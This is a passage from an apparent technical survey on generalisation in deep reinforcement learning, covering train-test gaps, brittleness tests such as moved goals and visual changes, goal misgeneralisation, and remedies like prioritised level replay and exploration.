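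Zhang, Ballas and Pineau saw test return rise and then fall on held-out seeds from the same generator, which is closer to an ordinary generalisation gap. In a harder version of Thrower with five possible goals, an agent trained on one seed first learned a simple behaviour that helped slightly on new seeds. Its test return then dropped as it fitted that seed more closely.

In the maze study, only a few agents with small training sets got worse on new mazes as they trained. Many others, especially those with larger training sets, kept a stable test return even after very long training.

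No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the maze or Walker2d curves exactly. The closest is in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026). PPO agents trained for 30 million steps on four simulated control tasks, each with one fixed set of physical properties. They were then tested on 100 variants of each task, made by multiplying two properties, such as mass and friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3. Training returns rose steadily, while test returns improved early and then levelled off or became unstable. This is clearer evidence of a lasting gap than of a rise and fall in test return.

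Some of the test variants may have been harder than the training conditions, but much of the shortfall came from narrow training. Agents trained with the same algorithm on 26 variants averaged 1,260 on the same Hopper test, against 622 for agents trained on one variant. In a pendulum-balancing task, the averages were 907 and 527. The agents trained on 26 variants also trained for longer (50 million steps), but the others had already stopped improving.

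### Choosing a checkpoint or algorithm by training return

If the test return peaks before the training return, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training return selects an overfitted policy. The validation episodes that Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend would not prevent this, because those episodes come from the training task. In a case like Walker2d, the experimenter needs validation conditions that resemble the expected disturbances.

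Choosing an algorithm by training return can fail for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on five control tasks, with four kinds of disturbance in each. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, the correlation between the variants' training returns and their test scores was negative. It reached −0.95 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, with noisy observations. Someone who chose the variant with the highest training return would often have picked one of the least robust.

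With only seven variants, a correlation must have a magnitude above about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 do. The number of negative results is more convincing than any single one, but they are not independent, because the same trained agents appear in all four results for a task.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more favourable pattern in Procgen. They compared seven PPO-based algorithms trained on 200 levels per game. For each game, they ranked the algorithms by training return and by test return, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The correlation was strongly positive in many games and negative in some others.

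In StarPilot, the three algorithms with the highest training returns also had the highest test returns, in the same order. The published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.82 between training and test returns. In Maze, the correlation is about −0.44. The algorithm with the second-highest training return, 9.0, had the lowest test return, 5.1, while the one with the highest test return, 6.3, ranked fourth in training. But with seven algorithms, a rank correlation must be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant, so the Maze result could be due to chance. Jiang and his co-authors also note that in most of the games with negative correlations, the algorithms either had little room left to improve or hardly made progress.

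The main outlier was prioritised level replay, which favours training levels where the agent seems to have more to learn. Its training return was below its test return in 13 of the 16 games, including StarPilot, where the training return was 2.6 and the test return 27.9. With plain PPO, the training return was the higher of the two in all 16 games. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how levels are chosen, since prioritised level replay's selection is meant to lower training performance, while the other six algorithms pick levels uniformly. A policy that scores 27.9 on new levels is very unlikely to play almost at random on ordinary training levels, so the 2.6 probably reflects practice on hard levels. Measuring the final policy again with all training levels played equally often would show whether this is right.

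A perfect rank correlation between training and test returns would not rule out overfitting, because the rankings would be identical even if every algorithm lost five points on new levels. In Bigfish, the two rankings largely agree, but one algorithm's return still drops from 19.9 in training to 11.2 on the test.

The two studies' results probably differ for two reasons. Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, while Zhao and colleagues changed the conditions between training and test. Procgen agents are also still far from the best possible training return, as Jiang and his co-authors point out, so an algorithm that learns more from its training levels can improve its return on both training and test levels. Once all agents have mastered their training levels, as in the maze study, training return no longer helps to choose between them.

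### Misreading a small gap

A small gap can mean that the agent has learned very little. One of the clearest examples is an eighth algorithm in the study by Jiang and colleagues, their own method, called EDE. It performed well in several Procgen games but failed in Miner:

| Miner | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDE | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Plain PPO | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |

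EDE has a much smaller gap, but its test return is below the 1.17 that Keshari measured for random play. PPO's return drops more on new levels because it learned far more in training, but its test return is still 12 times EDE's.

The agent may also have learned something useful only on levels unlike those in the original training and test sets. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) examined methods that generate new training levels while the agent learns. Some of these methods had a small gap because their agents did badly on both the original training set and the test set. These agents tended to do well on the generated levels, which had drifted away from the intended kind. The paper therefore proposes an additional measure, the "over-generalisation gap", to detect this drift.

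Another mistake is to prefer a smaller gap to a higher test return. Take four checkpoints from a constructed training run:

| Checkpoint | Training return | Return on validation levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap would select checkpoint 1, which is the worst of the four on new levels, and going by the highest training return would select checkpoint 4, which has overfitted. Checkpoint 2 is the best choice for similar levels, although its gap is three times that of checkpoint 1.

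The test return measures how well the agent does on the levels it is meant for. Jiang and his co-authors therefore say that one algorithm generalises better than another if it has a higher test return after the same amount of interaction with the training levels.

The gap is more useful for finding out what is wrong. Checkpoint 1 has a low return on both the training and test levels, so the agent probably needs to learn more from the levels it has. By checkpoint 4 it does well in training but poorly on new levels, so adding training levels would probably help more than further practice on the same ones.

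Kirk and colleagues, discussing supervised learning, mention two other uses for the gap. It can help to compare generalisation across benchmarks whose absolute scores are not comparable. Returns must be on a common scale for this, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the gap by ten. The gap can also reveal a promising method that has not yet improved the test return. Suppose a method lowers an agent's training return from 9 to 7 and leaves its test return at 6. The gap shrinks from 3 to 1, but the agent is no better on new levels. If a second method then restored the training return to 9 without widening the gap, the test return would rise to 8. This works only if the two methods do not interfere, which the experimenter can check by measuring the test return of an agent trained with both.

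## Finding brittleness that ordinary test levels miss

A policy can earn a high return on new levels, with no measurable gap, and still fail after a small change. The best CoinRun agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained took the coin in about 98% of episodes on training and test levels alike. This result could come from a policy that finds the coin and goes to it, or from one that avoids obstacles and runs to the right-hand end, ignoring the coin. The two policies score the same on held-out levels because every coin lies at the far right.

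The same applies to anything else that never varies, such as the starting position, the background colour or the movements of the enemies. A policy can rely on one of these regularities without losing return on held-out levels, because those levels share it. The policy is brittle if its return collapses when the regularity is removed but the task stays essentially the same. An experimenter can test for this by deliberately changing the levels, preferably one thing at a time, because a fall in return after several changes could come from any of them.

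### Changing where the agent starts

A trained agent mostly sees the states along its own route, because its actions decide where it goes next. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues divide the states of a game into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are those a different policy could reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid positions that no policy can reach from that start. They call good performance on off-policy states interpolation and good performance on unreachable states extrapolation, whereas Packer and colleagues use these words for values inside and outside the training range.

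The researchers tested agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each one. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. They built their own version of the game so they could edit the board. The agents used an improved form of DQN and normally began every episode in the same position.

To produce off-policy states, they let the agent take over partway through games played by four people or by other trained agents. They also made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. For unreachable states, they changed the board before play began, in one of five ways:

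- removing one to four enemies
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- adding a line segment
- filling in one to four segments
- starting the player somewhere else

In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though this removes only about 1% of the segments the agent could cover and leaves it slightly closer to finishing the board. With filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without covering any segment. The network's predictions of the agent's future reward were about right from the usual start but too high in off-policy and unreachable states, so they did not indicate the failure.

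Witty and colleagues tested whether the changed boards were simply harder by training a separate agent on each kind and comparing its return with the original agent's return on the normal board. The separate agents reached 94% of that return with an added segment, 90% with random starting positions, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a moved enemy. An agent can therefore learn to play these boards well, and the original agent failed on them because they were unfamiliar. On the board with fewer enemies, however, the separate agent reached only 14%. Removing enemies should make the game safer, so that agent probably learned badly, and a low return on this board is hard to interpret.

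Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, used the states of other agents on a larger scale. They trained 160 agents, ten for each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots. Each agent then had to take over from the others in the middle of an episode. They recorded 200 episodes per agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns and picked five states from each, leaving enough time after every state to test whether the new agent could keep going. An agent failed if the simulator ended the episode early, for example because the robot fell over.

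They call a state controllable if at least one high-return episode passes through it. The agent that produced the state serves as the comparison because it can nearly always continue from there. The table gives failure rates for PPO and for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions. The strangers were trained with the same algorithm as the agent under test and differed from it only in their random seeds.

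| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, strangers' states | SAC, own states | SAC, strangers' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

In videos, each SAC agent balanced the humanoid by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, and the posture varied between agents. This suggests that agents fell after taking over because they had to move the robot into their own posture without losing balance, which they had never practised. Ant has four legs and seldom falls, so its low failure rates may reflect the robot's stability more than the quality of the policies.

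Much of the failure from other agents' states was avoidable. Lan and colleagues also trained SAC agents that started some episodes from states they had visited earlier in training, and this cut the failure rate to less than a third in most settings without lowering the ordinary return. A state from the middle of another agent's episode may still be an unfairly difficult place to start, because the other agent's success shows only that some policy can continue from there, and that policy may itself be specialized.

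An agent that passes one test of brittleness may still fail another. In the experiment on Walker2d, PPO agents trained to withstand disturbed observations failed from 75.1% of the states that ordinary PPO agents had produced, slightly more often than the ordinary PPO agents did.

### Changing what the agent sees

An agent that learns from images can use anything in the picture that helps it earn reward, including details with no effect on the game. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call an agent's dependence on such details observational overfitting. Their main example is Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward for moving right. They trained the agent on 47 levels and tested it on 11 others.

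Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures. As the character runs right, the background slides left, so its position predicts progress. The timer also predicts progress, because an agent that plays a level the same way each time reaches the same places at the same times. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

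Covering the scoreboard during training raised the mean test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains of 8% and 11% are probably real. They are also modest, which suggests that the scoreboard was only one of several reasons for the poor test results.

Song and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model of what the agent observes in state s on level θ:

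observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f is the same on every level and represents useful features such as the character and its enemies. The function g differs between levels and represents the background. The function h combines the two into one image. Suppose that on a single training level the agent can work out the right action from either part. It could then use any mixture of the two:

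action = α × (action worked out from f) + (1 − α) × (action worked out from g)

Every value of α gives the same action on the training level and therefore the same training return. On a new level, g changes, so only a policy with α = 1 is sure to act correctly. For a simple linear version of the problem, the researchers prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves some weight on g, so a gap is unavoidable.

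Ordinary test levels can reveal this kind of overfitting if the background varies between levels. If every level has a black background, a policy that needs one will have no gap. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) therefore built a platform game in which the experimenter can change one visual feature without changing the movement rules or rewards. They trained PPO agents on one setting and tested them on another, using 34 pairs of settings and ten seeds per pair. An episode counted as a success if the character travelled at least 490 units.

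| What changed | Success, training appearance | Success, new appearance | Fall in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Other figures or shapes | 81% | 56% | 4.0% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30.5% |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 20.8% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% | 11.7% |

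Each figure averages the best results reached at any point in training, chosen separately for the two appearances. The figures for the new appearance are therefore upper limits on checkpoint performance, and the final checkpoints may well have done worse. The researchers also used a pilot run to choose pairs that included both mild and severe cases, so the averages do not estimate the effect of a typical visual change.

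Changes of appearance have an advantage over other tests, because the difficulty of the underlying game stays the same. Let O(o | s) be the probability that the game shows image o in state s. The policy's behaviour in that state is then:

π(a | s) = sum over all images o of π(a | o) × O(o | s)

A new appearance changes only O, so it can affect the return only by making the agent act differently in the same situations. A random player ignores the image, so its expected return is the same under both appearances, and a difference in random floors cannot explain the fall. The new appearance could still hide information the agent needs. When Cherepanov and colleagues added seven shapes identical to the character, success fell by 92%, but no agent could easily tell from a single image which shape it controlled. Turning a black background purple also cut success by 92%, and it is hard to see what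 information that would hide.

Two of the pairs, both with purple, lime and indigo backgrounds in the test, show how much the training images matter. Agents trained only on black backgrounds lost 98.9% of their success, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%.

The return alone can hide such failures. The game rewards new progress and deducts small amounts for time, jumping and standing still. When the layout changed from cyan to red, success fell from 86% to 32%, but the average return fell only from −119 to −280, still far above the −5,000 of a policy that always runs right and jumps. The success rate can also mislead, since that policy succeeds in 59% of episodes. An experimenter who records return, success and distance can see that the agent still moves well but finishes far less often.

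More recent methods resist visual changes better but are still affected by them. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained nine methods on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of distraction, such as new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. On six control tasks, the average test return ranged from 599 for the weakest method to 778 for their own method, VIGOR. On two robot-arm tasks, VIGOR's return still dropped from 332 with easy distractions to 146 with extreme ones. Ranking methods by test return shows which one copes best with distractions, but measuring how brittle a method is requires comparing its test return with its return on clean images.

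### Moving the goal

An agent may keep all its skills on a changed level but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this by moving the coin in CoinRun. The agents trained on levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, and were tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. They avoided obstacles as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. "Move right" had served as a proxy goal, one that earns the reward in training but does not match the intended goal elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent that is still capable pursues such a proxy on new levels.

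The agents sometimes took the coin anyway because it lay in their path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way took the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent took it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends may account for the whole difference. A random player's return would be too low a baseline for this test. The return of a capable player that cannot see the coin is fairer, and Langosco and colleagues estimated it by counting how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Their standard agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely.

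A proxy is a hypothesis about what the agent pursues, and further tests can narrow it down. To test whether the CoinRun agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agents passed through it all 114 times they reached it. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent would learn.

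Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels broke the link between goal and proxy there, and agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the moved-coin test and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues formally distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One assumes that the agent is trying to reach some goal, and the other that it follows a fixed rule with no goal. They define a policy as misgeneralising if its test reward is low and the goal explanation makes its path more probable than the other does. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and about 7% for the path of an agent that had got stuck. The calculation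 is impractical in larger games. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition sets no threshold for a "low" reward, so the experimenter has to choose one.

### When the revealing levels are rare

A generator may include a few levels where a policy can be perfect for the proxy and do badly on the true goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call these distinguishing levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.

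Suppose a fraction α of levels are distinguishing, and an agent pursuing the proxy earns 0 on those levels and 1 on all others. Its average return is 1 − α. If α is 1%, the agent earns 0.99 both in training and on held-out levels from the same generator, so the gap is zero. A test set of 200 such levels has a 13% chance of containing no distinguishing levels. An agent that learned the true goal would earn only 0.01 more, so ordinary training creates little pressure to learn that goal.

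The researchers tested this in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy is to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the mixture, failed in the corner and key games until α reached about 10%, but 1% was enough in the dish game.

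They compared this with training methods that aim for minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own:

regret(π, θ) = best possible return on level θ − return of π on level θ

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary chooses more of these levels. In theory, if the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels.

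Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the true goal in the corner game with α at 1%, where ordinary training failed. The most advanced version succeeded in all three games at every α above zero, but it used the exact best return for each level, which is rarely available. When it estimated that value from the highest return the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The agent was unlikely to reach high returns by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the regret there.

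### Logging the proxy's return as well

An agent can earn a low return on distinguishing levels because it has lost its skill or because it has the wrong goal. To tell which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the return the agents would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. They used this proxy return only for evaluation. The agents that failed after ordinary training had high true returns on non-distinguishing levels and high proxy returns on distinguishing ones, so they could still find their way through a new maze but were going to the wrong place.

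The comparison is especially clear in the dish game because an episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. Suppose agents A and B each reach the cheese in 20% of distinguishing levels. Agent A reaches the dish in 75% and runs out of time in 5%, while agent B reaches the dish in 20% and runs out of time in 60%. Their true returns are about the same, but A navigates well and needs training levels that separate the cheese from the dish, whereas B has trouble navigating.

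Proxy returns need a floor too, since an agent can reach the dish by accident, just as it can run into a coin. The method also depends on guessing the right proxy. If an agent competently pursues something nobody thought to log, both returns fall and the failure looks like lost skill. Watching some episodes can help catch such cases.

A wrong goal can even leave the true return almost unchanged. In a similar key game by Langosco and colleagues, agents collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half the keys. If there is time to open every chest anyway, the detour does not lower the undiscounted return, and only the number of keys collected reveals it.

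| Test | What stays fixed | What a fall in return shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a state that another agent or a person reached | Rules, appearance and goal | The policy cannot continue from states off its own route, if another agent can |
| Change one object on the board before play | Rules, goal and the rest of the board | The policy depends on familiar positions, if an agent trained on the changed board does well |
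| Change the background, colours or lighting | Rules, rewards and the underlying states | The policy relies on irrelevant appearance, if the change hides nothing it needs |
| Separate the goal from its proxy | Rules, reward function and the skills required | A wrong goal if the proxy return stays high, and probably lost skill if it falls too |

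## Why good training behaviour fails on new levels, and what helps

An agent can do well in training and badly on new levels for at least three reasons. Its policy may depend on which training level it is in, its training may not provide enough information about what a new level requires, and learning to estimate future reward may cause its network to distinguish between levels. These causes call for different remedies. A remedy can narrow the gap between training and test return just by lowering training return, so the evidence that it works is a higher test return.

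### Policies that depend on which level they are in

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with small mazes in which blue tiles lead to the goal and the agent sees only the squares next to it. Following the blue tiles works in every such maze. But if the agent can identify a training maze from its first view, it can memorise a route instead, and in one maze a shortcut makes the memorised route faster. An agent that has memorised routes is likely to take the wrong one in a new maze with the same first view.

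Mutual information measures how much a policy's behaviour gives away about the level. Suppose someone sees only the agent's action probabilities and has to guess which training level it is playing. The mutual information is the amount by which the probabilities reduce the guesser's uncertainty:

I(L; π) = H(i) − H(i | π)

L is the set of training levels, i is the level in play, and π is the policy's action probabilities. H(i) is the entropy of the level before the guesser sees the probabilities, and H(i | π) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. With 200 equally likely levels, H(i) is ln 200, or 5.30. The mutual information is then 5.30 if the probabilities always reveal the level, since no uncertainty remains, and 0 if they reveal nothing about it.

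Garcin and colleagues take a bound on the generalisation gap from earlier work by Bertrán and colleagues:

GenGap(π) ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) × I(L; π) )

|L| is the number of training levels. D is a constant large enough that the agent's expected return always lies between −D/2 and D/2. In a game that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, D is 2. For a policy that reveals its level completely, the bound is:

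- with 200 levels, √(8/200 × 5.30) = 0.46
- with 10,000 levels, √(8/10,000 × 9.21) = 0.086

The success rate could therefore fall by up to 46 percentage points with 200 levels, but by less than 9 with 10,000. Halving the mutual information at 200 levels would lower the limit from 46 points to 33.

The actual gap can exceed these limits. In RandomMazes with 16,000 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues measured a gap of 11.7 points, whereas the formula allows at most 7.0. A likely reason is that bounds of this type concern information about the whole training set, while the definition above counts only the information needed to identify the current maze. A policy that has memorised thousands of mazes holds far more than that. The formula is still a useful guide, suggesting more training levels and policies that depend less on the level.

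Garcin and colleagues also tested whether mutual information correlates with the gap in practice. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then used a simple classifier to identify the level from the last network layer that the policy shares with the value estimate (the agent's prediction of its future reward). The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Across games and ways of choosing training levels, the correlation between this layer's mutual information and the gap was 0.6. The policy may not use all the information in this layer, so the layer's mutual information is only an upper limit on the policy's.

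Reducing mutual information does not by itself make an agent better. When the researchers favoured training levels that were hard for the classifier to identify, its accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest of any method they tried, but the test scores were also the lowest because the agents had learned less in training.

### More levels, regularisation and added randomness

Adding training levels has the clearest support. In the CoinRun experiment, the deeper network's gap closed almost entirely through better play on new levels.

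When more levels are not available, regularisation can help. It covers methods that make it harder for a network to fit details of its training data. Cobbe and colleagues compared several of them on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels:

- A weight penalty, or L2 regularisation, adds a cost for large network weights. It clearly narrowed the gap, and a strength of 10⁻⁴ worked best.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. It had a smaller effect than the weight penalty and worked best at a rate of 10%.
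- Data augmentation covered parts of each image with randomly coloured rectangles. This improved the results on new levels.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of images. It also gave a clear improvement.
- Added randomness came either from replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or from a larger reward for keeping the policy's entropy high. Each version improved generalisation more than any of the other methods.

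The agents trained with added randomness may lead partly because they trained for longer, 512 million steps compared with 256 million for the agents with a weight penalty. The benefit of randomness also depends on the game, since sticky actions and random starts did not prevent overfitting in the mazes of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues.

Many of these methods aim to stop the agent from relying on irrelevant details of the image. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) tested the limits of that approach in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* by hiding the walls and the goal in Procgen's Maze. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, and it still solved 85% of them, presumably by bumping into walls and working out from its own movements which maze it was in. On new mazes it did about as well as a random policy.

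### Prioritised level replay

Another remedy keeps the same training levels but changes how often the agent plays each one. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, use this procedure:

1. At the start of an episode, the program chooses between a level the agent has never played and a replay. The more training levels the agent has seen, the more likely a replay becomes.
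2. After the episode, the level gets a score, which is the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates during that episode.
3. The program ranks the levels by score. The level with rank r gets a score probability P_S proportional to (1/r)^(1/β), where a smaller β favours the top ranks more strongly.
4. Each level also gets a staleness probability P_C, proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played it. If the agent last played three levels 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago, their staleness probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%.
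5. For a replay, the program draws a level from a mixture of the two:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C

In the Procgen experiments, β and ρ were both 0.1. The second-ranked level then has only 1/1,024 of the top level's score weight, so about 90% of replays go to whichever level currently has the highest score. The staleness term matters because old scores become unreliable as the policy changes. Using only scores or only staleness gave considerably worse results than picking levels uniformly.

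In experiments with 200 training levels and ten runs per game, prioritised level replay significantly reduced the generalisation gap in 7 of the 16 Procgen games. It also raised the final test return or made test return rise faster in 10 games. The average test return was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, but the gain would be 17% without BigFish, where test return rose from 3.7 to 10.9. In Maze, Heist, Jumper and Dodgeball, test return changed by 0.1 or less.

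Training more often on hard levels can lower the measured training return, which makes the gap look too small. Garcin and colleagues count every training level equally when they calculate the gap, and they still found that training more often on hard levels reduced it. This measurement problem is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel explain the benefit as an automatic curriculum. An agent predicts its return well on levels it always solves or always fails. Its largest errors occur on levels it solves only sometimes, so it practises mainly on those. In two MiniGrid tasks, training moved from easier to harder levels without any information about their difficulty, which supports this explanation.

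### Training levels that no longer resemble the test

A drawback of choosing levels selectively is that the agent no longer trains on the mix of levels it will meet in the test. Garcin and colleagues found that in 3 of the 16 Procgen games, sampling levels by value error lowered the return on the training levels without improving the test return.

They looked more closely at one of these games, Miner, by increasing the number of training levels. With uniform sampling, the gap narrowed because the test return rose. With sampling by value error, it narrowed because the return on the training levels fell. The agents had not failed to learn, since on their own selection of levels they did as well as the uniformly trained agents. They had specialised in the wrong mix. To detect this, the researchers propose a second measure:

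ShiftGap(π) = return on the levels as sampled in training − return with all training levels counted equally

In a constructed example, two agents both average 8.0 on the training levels, weighted by how often they practised each one. Agent A sampled levels uniformly, so it also averages 8.0 when all training levels count equally, and it gets 7.0 on the test. Agent B averages 6.5 over all training levels counted equally and 6.2 on the test. B has the smaller generalisation gap, 0.3 against 1.0, but its ShiftGap is 1.5 because its average falls from 8.0 to 6.5 when all training levels count equally.

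Generating extra levels can shift the mix further. Garcin and colleagues showed this in a MiniGrid task where moss tends to grow near the goal and lava far from it. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so it should head for moss. A generator that places tiles freely destroys this pattern, and agents trained with such generators did badly on the test levels even though their gaps were small.

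Data-regularised environment design (DRED) trains a generative model on 512 starting levels and creates new levels by blending pairs of them. It adds a new level only if the agent has solved it at least once. The agent sees almost only the starting levels early in training, and DRED gradually introduces the generated ones. On 2,048 held-out levels, DRED's return was 1.2 times that of the next best method. It also solved about three times as many levels as the next best method in mazes nine times the size of the training ones.

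A version of the method that replaced the generative model with random edits to existing levels did much better when the edited levels came in gradually than when the program could use them freely from the start. The results come from five runs on a task designed to expose this problem, and the method needs control over the contents of each level, which Procgen does not offer.

### Uncertainty about the new level

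*Why Generalization in RL Is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) argues that an agent can see the whole screen and still lack information it needs. Many rules for playing a game can fit a limited set of training levels equally well. On a new level, those rules may lead to different actions, and the agent's training doesn't determine which rule is right.

The agent is therefore in the same position as one that cannot see part of its surroundings, even if every wall and key is visible. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot observe the full state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. The best policy on the training levels may be to commit to one action in each situation, even when the best policy on a new level may be to try several.

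Suppose one of three doors leads to an exit, and a sign shows which. Each try gives a reward of −1, reaching the exit adds 10, and the episode ends after ten tries. The agent has learned the signs on its training levels, so it always picks the right door first and gets a return of +9. On a new level the sign is unfamiliar, and the agent's best estimate is that the three doors have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of leading to the exit. Trying a wrong door leaves the screen unchanged.

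| Strategy on the new level | Chance of reaching the exit | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the likeliest door | 50% | −0.5 |
| Pick a door at random each time | 98% | 6.9 |
| Try each door once, likeliest first | 100% | 8.3 |

An agent that always follows its best guess makes the same mistake ten times if the guess is wrong. Acting at random is much better, and remembering which doors have failed is better still. Training on familiar signs doesn't push the agent to learn either alternative, because its first guess is always correct on those signs. This could also explain why Keshari's greedy agents scored below random play in Miner.

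Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm called LEEP. It trains several policies on different subsets of the training levels and, in effect, acts more randomly where they disagree. According to Zisselman and colleagues, LEEP was the first method to improve substantially on plain PPO in Maze, where their comparison gave it a test return of 6.6, against 5.6 for PPO. But LEEP did far worse than PPO in several other games, including StarPilot, where it scored 3.2 and PPO scored 24.9.

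### Exploring more during training

An agent that explores more during training also has less to be unsure about. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu show this in a 5-by-5 grid, small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every action in every cell. During training the agent always starts in one corner and walks along an edge to the goal. In the test it starts in another corner, farther from the goal. Each step reduces the return by 0.04, and reaching the goal adds 2.

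They compared an ε-greedy agent with one that adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried and picks the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) + c × √(ln t / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return after taking action a in cell s. N(s, a) is how many times it has taken that action there, t is the total number of steps so far, and c sets the size of the bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. Over 100 runs, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the test start, while the ε-greedy agent's results were much worse and varied widely. The training returns were equally good, so the difference in test return came from what the agents had learned about cells off the training route.

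Their algorithm for larger games, EDE, replaces the count with disagreement within an ensemble. Several copies of the network's final layers predict the distribution of future returns, and the agent favours actions on which the copies disagree. This disagreement is different from the spread within each copy's prediction. If all the copies predict that an action will return either 0 or 10, the outcome is uncertain, but more practice may not make it less so. If some predict 0 and others predict 10, more practice can resolve the disagreement. Exploring by both disagreement and spread gave significantly worse test results than exploring by disagreement alone.

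On Procgen, EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it is based on. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from faster learning in general. EDE also requires more computation, and it hardly learned in Miner.

### Exploring at test time

Zisselman and colleagues let the agent explore on the new level. They first trained a policy only to explore. Its reward at each step depends on how much the current image differs from similar images earlier in the episode, so it learns to visit as many distinct places as possible. The policy has a memory, which helps it avoid revisiting places.

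With 200 training levels, the exploring policies had much smaller gaps than policies trained on the games' ordinary rewards:

| Game | Gap when trained on game reward | Gap when trained to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

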